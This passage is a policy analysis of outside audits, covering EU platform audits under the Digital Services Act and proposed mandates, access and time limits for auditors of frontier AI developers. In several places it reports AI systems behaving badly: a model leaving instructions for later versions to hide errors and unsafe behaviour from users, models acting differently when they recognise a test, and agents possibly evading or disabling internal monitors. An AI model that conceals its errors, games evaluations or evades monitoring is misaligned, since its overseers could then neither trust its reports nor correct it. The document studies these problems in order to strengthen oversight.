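An auditor can't judge whether a platform acts "promptly" or deals with users who "frequently" post illegal content until someone defines those words. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY left this to Meta when it audited Facebook. EY used the text of the law as its criteria and added "management's definition" of the vague terms where one existed. Its contract with Meta said that it would not give opinions on legal interpretation. In later audits, Google likewise took responsibility for interpreting the law and setting the benchmarks for the 2025 audit of its Play app store, and BDO's audit report on X (2025) gives X the same responsibility.

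Holznagel objects that an auditor who works this way checks whether the company followed its own reading of the law. For example, Article 38 requires platforms to offer a feed that does not depend on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that the one on Facebook and Instagram did not stay switched on. EY did not mention the problem, and Holznagel suggests this was because the auditor had never worked out what a real choice of feed would require.

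The tests seem to have been thin. To check that Facebook acknowledges reports of illegal content, EY says it inspected "a submission" and confirmed that a receipt went out. In its audit of how YouTube assesses systemic risk, EY examined the company's scoring criteria and thresholds, but it is unclear whether EY asked if they were the right ones. Platforms must also assess risks before they launch a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Albert notes that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any launch had needed an assessment.

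The most surprising omission is the algorithms that choose what users see. In the YouTube audit, EY declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in other audits. EY said this was because algorithms can be biased or fail to work as intended, but Holznagel reasonably replies that these risks are a reason to examine the algorithms.

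The Act entitles auditors to all relevant data and to access to the company's premises, so a lack of expertise may have been a bigger obstacle than a lack of access. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* notes that most of the firms' experience came from checking financial and sustainability reports, and that they had little shared guidance on how to audit a platform.

Outsiders have trouble judging how good the auditors' work was. Companies may remove confidential material from the published reports, and *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of four first-round audits, had to rely on these public versions. Even the remaining text was often too vague. According to Albert, researchers consistently complained that they could not tell what methods the auditors had used or what evidence they had relied on. The redacted passages might not supply those details, and some of the tests may have been as slight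 as they sound.

### Audit opinions beside the Commission's findings

These auditors' opinions are hard to check against the Commission's findings about the same companies, because most of the auditors gave no opinion where the Commission was already investigating. In the Facebook audit alone, EY withheld its conclusion on 14 provisions because, it said, the Commission might have evidence EY had not seen. An industry group to which EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong had recommended this approach in many such cases. Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds no basis in Article 37 for skipping these provisions, and they are the ones on which a second opinion would be most useful.

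X's first audit was the exception, because FTI gave its opinions even though the Commission had been investigating the company since December 2023. Some of those opinions were negative. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the data risks but did not produce it. X then declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the continuing investigation, and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating.

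In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. It had not yet ruled on the risk duties on which FTI's audit had failed the company, so the fine neither confirmed nor contradicted FTI's opinions on them. By KPMG's count, the Commission had opened 15 investigations under the Act, reached preliminary findings in five and concluded three. There are few official findings to compare with the audits, and auditors' silence on contested areas rules out many of those comparisons. As long as auditors avoid these areas, nobody will build up a record of how often they are right.

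### What the audits brought to light

The European audits made some information public for the first time. They showed that Facebook counts an answer to a user's appeal as "timely" if it comes within 72 hours, and that it begins to treat a user as a frequent offender after seven infringements in a year, when the penalty is a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers this lenient, and could say so only because the audit report disclosed the benchmark. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* describes the audits as more useful on average than the risk assessments that companies wrote about themselves.

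*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) makes a stronger case for legally required audits. It examines the 19 first-round reports and concludes that auditors found significant discrepancies in how platforms carried out their transparency duties. Platforms had published figures on content moderation for years, and nobody outside could verify them. If figures required by law can be unreliable, even a mediocre auditor may be better than none. New York's law also affected at least one employer, which told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city.

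Writers at the Center for Democracy and Technology have warned that assessments done to satisfy a law tend to be minimal. Most of the evidence from New York and Europe fits. FTI's audit of X shows that the European rules allowed an auditor to do more. FTI ran readability tests on X's terms of service to judge whether they were clear, and stated the standard it had applied. It later lost X as a client, which gave other firms little encouragement to do the same.

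### What carries over to frontier AI

Missing audits should be less of a problem for frontier AI than in New York. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and laws can identify them by computing power and revenue, so a company could not easily avoid notice by redescribing how it uses its software. It might still be able to choose which models or incidents the auditor examines. Unless the law specifies these, outsiders, like the students, would be unable to tell whether a missing result was a violation.

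Frontier auditors cannot use the impact ratio, because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes comparable to the thousands of applicant outcomes that a hiring auditor can count to calculate a rate. New York's audit summaries were public and followed a set format, so the Comptroller's staff could review the same documents as the city and reach a different answer. That advantage will be hard to match in frontier audits.

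Frontier auditors also start with different skills. METR and Apollo Research exist to test models, and METR has already published an unfavourable judgment on one of Anthropic's risk arguments, so they seem unlikely to disclaim any opinion on the algorithm. But if laws require many more audits than these groups can do, large professional firms may do much of the work. The European experience suggests that a right to full access will not by itself make those firms examine systems thoroughly.

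The European lesson about benchmarks applies most directly to frontier AI. No regulator had defined adequate control of a systemic risk, so most DSA auditors checked procedures and used the company's own definitions. Similarly, no regulator has set how much risk of catastrophe from an AI model is acceptable, and auditors could use the benchmarks a frontier developer has already written into its safety framework.

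## What the auditor is asked to judge

Whether auditors use a developer's own benchmarks depends on their mandate, which sets the question they must answer, the standard they apply and who receives the answer. Lawmakers and companies have proposed several mandates for auditors of frontier AI.

### Illinois and the compliance audit

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York already had comparable safety laws, but neither required an annual audit. An early version of New York's bill included one, but legislators removed it before the bill became law.

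The Illinois Act's audit duty covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each of them must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the capabilities it treats as dangerous, the security of its unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. The Act does not say how dangerous a model must be before the developer must act. A developer could therefore satisfy the Act with a lenient framework that covers all ten subjects.

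The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied". If there were material deviations, the auditor must explain them and recommend ways to improve compliance. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the responsibility and power to carry out the framework. The rest of the report covers the audit itself: its methods, the information the auditor reviewed, the people who took part, their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor's signature.

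The Act does not define substantial compliance. Suppose a developer promised 40 tests before each release and ran 39. By that count it complied almost perfectly, but the missing test may have been the one that checks whether the model can help with biological weapons. Readers could still learn of the omission if the auditor considered it material. Financial auditors treat an error as material if it could influence people who rely on the accounts. An auditor of AI developers could sensibly ask whether a deviation might have changed the decision to release a model, but the Act does not require it to.

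The audit covers only the section of the Act on frameworks and related disclosures. The duty to report a serious incident to the state within 72 hours is in another section, so the auditor need not check it. But the audited section also bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from its models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. An auditor who found internal evidence that a model was far more dangerous than the developer had said would therefore have grounds to report a deviation, even if the developer had fully followed its framework. Perhaps few auditors will read their job so broadly, given how cautious the EU's platform auditors have been.

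Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The term "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from accounting. HB5391, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, defines it as the standards that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets for audits of financial statements. Accountants follow those standards when they check a company's accounts, and the company follows a separate body of accounting principles when it draws them up. Frontier AI has no settled equivalent of either. Brundage and colleagues called standards for outside assessment "nascent" in January 2026. In November, OpenAI said that none existed for embedded evaluations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Unless somebody writes such standards before 2028, each Illinois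 auditor will have to choose its own methods and defend them as best practice.

A compliance audit is still worth having. The developer has to publish its framework, so outsiders can judge whether it is weak. They cannot see whether the developer follows it, but an auditor with inside access can tell them. Two auditors looking at the same records would usually agree on whether a test took place.

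A developer that promises more gives its auditor more to find fault with, so developers have a reason to promise less. The Act partly remedies this by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public could at least see if it weakened its promises.

### The FRONTIER Act and adequacy

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add a judgment of adequacy for the biggest developers. Its sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and the House referred it to two committees, where it was still waiting in September. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on frontier developers,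 so the Illinois audits might never begin if it passed. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the Illinois law among the bill's targets.

The bill sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and spending over the previous three years:

- A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, although the auditor would check compliance only with the framework. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which Illinois does not.
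- A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It would need the compliance audit too, and would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), an auditor that the Commerce Department licenses. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, for models in internal use as well as those on the market.

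The standard for adequacy is that a model's anticipated benefits must "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have done so by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. The assessment must consider the probability and size of both the benefits and the risks.

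### Would two auditors agree?

The simplest reading of this standard is a comparison of expected values. Let *B* be the expected benefit of the model, *q* the chance that it causes a catastrophe, and *L* the loss if it does. The safeguards are adequate if

*B* > *q* × *L*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two competent auditors agree that a model's benefits are worth $50 billion and that a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. One puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, so the expected loss is $2 billion and the model passes. The other puts it at 1 in 20, so the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. The auditors have no record of AI catastrophes to check their estimates against, and specialists' estimates of the risk from advanced AI differ by at least this much.

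The benefits are just as open to dispute. The bill doesn't specify whether an auditor should count everything the model does or only its improvement over older models that remain available. If an older model could do nearly all the same work, the benefit might fall from $50 billion to $1 billion, and the model would fail even on the more optimistic estimate of risk. The bill also leaves auditors to decide what value to put on lives and how to weigh gains to customers against deaths among people who never used the model.

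Even auditors who agreed on every number might be uneasy that the comparison permits more risk from a more useful model. A model worth $500 billion would pass with a 1 in 10 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. On this reading, a developer whose model already passed could also omit a $1 million safeguard that would halve the remaining risk. Courts in negligence cases often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and that comparison would count heavily against the developer.

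Regulations could make the auditors' judgments more consistent. Each organisation that applies for a licence would propose its own metrics and methods, so two IVOs might well choose different ones. But the Commerce Department would have to approve those plans and set minimum requirements for assessments, and it could use those powers to impose common assumptions about benefits and losses. It could also order a second assessment to see whether another assessor reached the same finding.

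Without such rules, two competent auditors would probably agree on extreme cases and on specific defects, such as a monitor that misses most attempts at misuse. In a close case they could easily reach opposite verdicts. Readers could see where the auditors disagreed if each gave its estimates of the benefits and risks, but the bill does not require those estimates.

Better evidence would narrow only part of this disagreement. It is a political question how much risk of mass death a society should accept for cheaper software or faster medical research, and the bill would leave much of the answer to private auditors. Supporters of adequacy assessments can reply that developers now answer that question themselves whenever they release a model.

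### Apollo's four claims

An auditor can avoid such large questions by checking a few specific claims. Apollo Research has a mandate of this kind under the programme that the company announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluator explains that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the alignment or control mechanisms that apply to them or their successors. What appears to be OpenAI's own wording, which Mowshowitz reproduces, sets out four claims for Apollo to assess:

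1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

Apollo's own announcement turns these into questions, such as whether training incentivises subversion, which makes it a little easier to report a mixed answer.

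These claims are much easier to test than a claim that a model is safe. But the first three are negative, so one clear counterexample would refute any of them, while failing to find one supports them only as far as the search went. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during its training for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Whether that contradicts any of the four claims depends on which models and dates they cover, and on whether hiding errors from a user counts as subverting a control. UA.News adds that Apollo's access extends only to agreed claims, models and periods, so a problem in a model outside the agreement would not affect the result.

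The claim about detection supports the claims about testing and internal use. If models can conceal their reasoning, clean logs are weak evidence that they did not attempt subversion. Earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour, so clean test results are weak evidence too. If Apollo found no subversion in tests or internal use but could not say whether subversive reasoning would be detectable, its report would offer little reassurance.

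None of the four claims covers criminal misuse or theft of OpenAI's models, so both could happen even if all four claims were true. A developer that helps choose the claims can also choose ones it expects to be true.

METR has a more open mandate at OpenAI. It will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within that run. This kind of search is better at finding problems that nobody thought to make a claim about, but its result is harder to state as a yes or no.

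The interpretability company Goodfire is also an embedded assessor at OpenAI, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. It may do a great deal for safety, but it is not an audit on the public's behalf.

### The EU's code of practice

In Europe, outside evaluators contribute evidence to a decision the developer makes. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to supplement their own testing of models that could pose systemic risks with tests by qualified independent evaluators.

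The code lets a developer do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe, with regard to the risk in question, as a suitable reference model. The second is when the developer started looking early but could not appoint anyone qualified, and it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In either case, it has to justify the omission in its report to the EU's AI Office.

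The exception for similar models saves evaluators from repeating work on minor updates. But a series of small updates can add up to a large change, and the developer makes the initial comparison. The exception for a shortage of evaluators could matter a lot while the field is so small.

When outside evaluators take part, they measure what the model can do or tends to do. The developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether the model meets them, subject to the AI Office's supervision. An evaluator may therefore contradict the developer's test results without giving an opinion on whether the safeguards are good enough.

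### A broader mandate and four levels of confidence

Brundage and colleagues propose a mandate that combines several of these tasks. Besides verifying claims, their auditor would apply three standards: the developer's own policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. The audits would cover four areas of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or help with weapons;
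- unintended behaviour, such as deleting important files or escaping human control;
- information security, including the theft of models and of users' data;
- "emergent social phenomena", or harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm.

By their reckoning, the California and New York laws leave out the social harms and only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour. The European code covers everything except some of the social harms. The reference to best practices would let an auditor criticise a framework that is weaker than those of competing developers, but it would help less if every developer had the same weakness.

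The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in the same paper describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusion, whether that conclusion is favorable or not. In principle, an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical work | A conclusion it could support | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months testing one system, with some internal documents and interviews | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
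| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months, with deeper access to key systems, company records and staff | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, or collusion |
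| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at AAL-1. Conclusions at that level go out of date quickly.

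The level of assurance does not show whether the auditor had a useful question to answer, because an auditor with enough time and access could become almost certain that a company had followed a bad framework.

### A faithful developer with a weak framework

Suppose a developer's framework calls for special safeguards against biological misuse only if a model outscores professional virologists on a test the developer wrote. Its new model scores slightly below the virologists. The developer runs the test on time, records the result, obtains every required approval and releases the model without the safeguards. But outside specialists believe even a much weaker model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

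An Illinois auditor would report substantial compliance and might well praise the internal controls. Any recommendations would be about how to better follow a framework the developer already follows. The auditor could object only if the developer had misled the public, for example by calling the biological risk negligible when its own evidence suggested otherwise. An auditor under the White House accord could also be satisfied.

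A compliance auditor under the FRONTIER Act would say much the same. The Commerce Department's minimum requirements might rule out such a high threshold, but nobody has written them yet.

An IVO assessing adequacy should identify the threshold as a deficiency and recommend a lower one. Its overall verdict is harder to predict, because it could still find the risk acceptable if it thought the model's benefits were large enough.

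If the auditor's job were to verify claims, the result would depend on which claim the developer put forward. An auditor could confirm that a model scored below the developer's threshold without testing whether it gives amateurs substantial help with biological weapons. A developer worried that the model might fail the second test would naturally prefer the claim about the threshold.

Under the European code, an outside evaluator might run that test and show that the model helps amateurs. The developer would then compare the finding with criteria it had written. If the developer could show that the model was no riskier than a suitable older one, there might be no outside test.

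The broader audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would confirm that the developer followed its framework and then compare the threshold with industry practice. If other developers acted at a lower score, the auditor would report that the threshold was weak. At AAL-1 the auditor could report this only for the model it examined, but at AAL-2 it could also examine some of the company's other models.

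### How to write a clear mandate

The six companies that agreed in December 2026 to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" have not yet given that auditor a clear mandate. The phrase does not say which models the auditor should examine, what would count as safe, or who should hear the answer. A clear mandate for one part of the job might read as follows:

*Determine whether any model that the company released or used internally between January and June could give amateurs substantial help in making a biological weapon. Count the help as substantial if amateurs with the model complete twice as many of the specified laboratory planning tasks as amateurs with only a search engine. Report the answer to the state attorney general and the public, with the level of assurance.*

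The factor of two is arbitrary, and a regulator might choose a stricter one. But people can argue about it before the audit, and two auditors who applied it would be answering the same question. The mandate should also name whoever chose the factor, since readers will trust it less if the developer chose it.

Mentioning internal models guards against what Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's flagship model and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company. The dates matter because a small change, such as giving a model a new tool or relaxing a filter, can make a finding obsolete. The mandate should therefore list the changes that would invalidate the auditor's conclusion.

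A mandate should also require the auditor to state, beside its verdict, the most closely related important question it did not answer. In the example above, the Illinois auditor would have to write that the developer complied with its framework, but that the audit did not consider whether the framework's threshold for biological risk was low enough.

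## What auditors can see and how long they have

An auditor with a clear question also needs the evidence to answer it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a developer's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, ever try to evade the company's internal monitoring. Querying the models, studying their internals and training records, reading company documents, and talking to staff would each give part of the answer.

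### From queries to conversations

Outside evaluators have typically tested models through an API, an interface for sending inputs to a model and reading its replies, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the policy group GovAI. Evaluators often get a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. They can still choose their own methods, as they did when OpenAI had outside teams test GPT-5 in areas such as deception, laboratory planning and hacking.

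Querying a model is a good way to show that it can do something. If an agent disables a monitor during a test, the test shows it has that ability. If it doesn't, it may still be able to, because the evaluator may have used the wrong prompt or the model may have recognised the test. The evaluator's test setup will also differ from the one the company uses. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from testing a model to testing a whole system, and then to testing several agents working together, adds sources of variation to the result.

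An evaluator with access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can examine the activity inside the network as well as its output. Training records show which behaviour earned a reward. If a model scored well whenever it hid a mistake, the records could explain a habit that ordinary tests reveal only occasionally. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that outsiders need controlled access to a model's internals and the history of its training data to find hidden vulnerabilities. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed draft EU rules that would let the European Commission demand weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. But methods for interpreting a model's internals are still too unreliable to establish on their own whether it has learned a habit such as hiding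 mistakes, and training records do not show how agents behave once staff start using them.

Company documents let an auditor check the developer's reasoning. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR did not need access to a model to find this. Documents are much less useful for checking whether the company left something out, and a well-written monitoring policy does not prove that the monitors work.

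Testing monitoring systems requires trying to defeat them. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

Employees can tell an auditor things that nobody wrote down, such as a warning that a manager dismissed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that they "help you find your blind spots". An employee may also be mistaken or bear a grudge, so an auditor should treat what they say as a lead to check. If an engineer mentions that one project's agents run outside the monitoring system, the auditor can check the logs and then test those agents.

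### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced the terms of its three access tiers on 15 October 2026. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and have more freedom to publish. Only METR's team of six is in the top tier, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

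Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. METR's six-person team cannot read everything that a company of thousands produces, so this permission may be as useful as the team's access to systems.

Anthropic withholds three categories of information from METR: customer data, legally privileged material, and the architecture of its models' neural networks. Withholding customer data is easy to defend because customers did not agree to an inspection, though it makes misuse of Claude harder to study. Withholding material under legal privilege, which covers confidential communication between a company and its lawyers, is more problematic. After an incident, a company may have its lawyers lead the inquiry, and METR might then not see the frankest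 account of what went wrong. Architecture is irrelevant to many safety questions, but a new design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would directly affect whether anyone could monitor the model.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the September letter from evaluators and researchers, allows fewer exceptions. It calls for evaluators to have the same access as senior employees doing comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. Anthropic's terms for METR give slightly less access than that, but more than anything OpenAI announced a month later.

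### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI promised its four assessors access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The access includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. What each assessor gets depends on its task. The table draws on accounts by ITPro, Mowshowitz, UA.News and Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

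| Assessor | Task | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test four claims about whether models subvert controls | Relevant code and datasets; training results with rewards and available reasoning; queries to checkpoints | Only agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI selects the employees |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further assessment of monitors is planned | Checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records | The first phase covers one training run |
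| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own post-training alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI approves all of these in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyse model internals to monitor training and fix unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | The companies have published few details |

Critics say these agreements fall short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September, and judging by the published terms, they are right. Von Arx pointed out that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Engineers often discuss a model's odd behaviour in chat long before anyone writes a report about it, if anyone ever does, so an evaluator who can search the chat may find a problem that nobody thought to mention.

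METR had asked for more access than it got. In October it published a proposal for assessing the alignment of unreleased models, under which evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI acknowledged, in a footnote to its announcement, that METR's assessment would be less expansive than the proposal.

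The narrower access may be enough for some of the work, such as examining whether training rewarded subversion, which Apollo can do without reading office chat. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, but it can withhold data on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. The limits on access matter more when Apollo asks whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, because the evidence could be anywhere in the company.

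OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It expects to "deepen these relationships over time" and to help establish best practices, and it says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The industry has indeed not agreed on a standard, but OpenAI had several documents to draw on. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the EU, had published a best-practice document on evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter was two months old. Charnock and colleagues had recommended in September that developers give evaluators whatever they request unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and that they tell the evaluators that reason. OpenAI could have adopted that rule, or opened its chat to assessors, without waiting for the rest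 of the industry.

### Four days, six days and four months

Time limits can make good access much less useful. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, one fewer than agreed. According to AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator has a 60% chance of finding a serious problem in 20 days, and that the chance of finding it is the same on each day until it turns up. The chance of finding it within *t* days is then

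1 − 0.4^(*t*/20).

This gives a 20% chance of finding a serious problem in five days and 17% in four. Losing a day mattered little compared with the original decision to allow only five. If 30% of models have a serious problem, and the evaluator publishes everything it finds, a clean report lowers the chance of a problem to 15% after 20 days of testing, but only to 26% after four. Real testing is less regular than the formula assumes. Evaluators may spend the first day or two getting their tools to work, which would make four days worse than calculated here, but they may also find the most obvious problems early.

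The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in were short of time too. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Between them, that is 18 person-days on site. Charnock and colleagues write that the researchers could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

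The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The review still gave the public an outside account of the incident, but readers should trust it less on points that only the agents checked.

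Evaluators will probably have to keep using AI to review records, since a large company's agents produce far more than people can read. They could estimate the AI's error rate by rereading a random sample of the records it reviewed. Suppose the AI labels 50,000 records harmless, and the evaluators reread 200 of them and find four harmful ones. The error rate would be about 2%, so the AI may have missed roughly 1,000 harmful records. The evaluators could then decide whether to search again, and readers would know how far to trust the result.

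Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is much larger. Six people working full time for four months would put in about 500 working days. But developers keep changing their models and monitoring, so even a thorough review goes out of date. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Where that is not yet possible, they suggest regular reviews that can run longer if evaluators need more time, and a further investigation after any serious incident. Unannounced assessments, which they also list as an option, would make it harder for a company to prepare before the evaluators arrived.

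### When employees talk to evaluators

Employees may hesitate to talk to an evaluator if they think they could be fired for it. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in the autumn of 2026. The company says they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them say they were dismissed because of their contacts with outside evaluators. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He has since accused OpenAI of quietly going back on Altman's promise of employee-like access.

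Outsiders cannot tell which account of the dismissals is right, because they have seen neither the messages nor the rules. If the two employees are right, OpenAI punished them for helping an investigation it had invited. If OpenAI is right, the staff who dealt with evaluators may not have had clear rules about what they could share. Either way, a colleague who knows about a problem now has a reason to keep quiet.

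The November terms for Apollo could add to this caution. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI can then make sure the employee does not disclose secrets unrelated to the assessment. But an employee who is worried about a decision by management would probably have to let management know they wanted to talk to Apollo. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

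A protected channel would need written rules about what employees may tell evaluators, private conversations that need no approval, and a ban on punishing anyone who follows the rules in good faith. Someone outside the employee's chain of command should settle disputes. METR proposed private staff interviews in October, according to Reuters, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for candid one-on-one conversations. The letter also calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation, but its list of conditions does not mention protecting employees, who have more to lose.

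### What developers need to protect

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders access. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. An evaluator who works on site for months will also come across secrets by accident. Some of this security also protects the public, because anyone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

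Evaluators can work under tight security and still see a lot. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review of its monitoring system. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, but they could study internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. Charnock and colleagues argue that embedding evaluators can be safer than having them work remotely, because the company does not have to send sensitive material outside. They also suggest background checks, keeping evaluators physically apart from unrelated work, and cooling-off periods that restrict them from moving straight to a competitor.

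These measures mostly limit what evaluators can carry away. Limits on what they can see weaken the audit more, and a developer should have to justify each one. It might reasonably hide the design of an unreleased product from someone testing monitors, but it would have a weaker case for hiding the monitors' failure rate, even if a competitor would like to know it. Some precautions also work against each other. For example, an escort who listens to interviews protects secrets but makes it harder for employees to speak freely.

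Embedding also takes up employees' time, and Charnock and colleagues accept that it may slow or displace other work. They suggest standard contracts and a company liaison to reduce the burden.

### What AEF-1 makes evaluators disclose

Conrad Stosz of Transluce and colleagues from several organisations wrote AEF-1 for the AI Evaluator Forum. Evaluators who follow it complete a checklist about the terms of their work. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to use it.

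Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes several of its provisions. The developer must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it, and say whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor.

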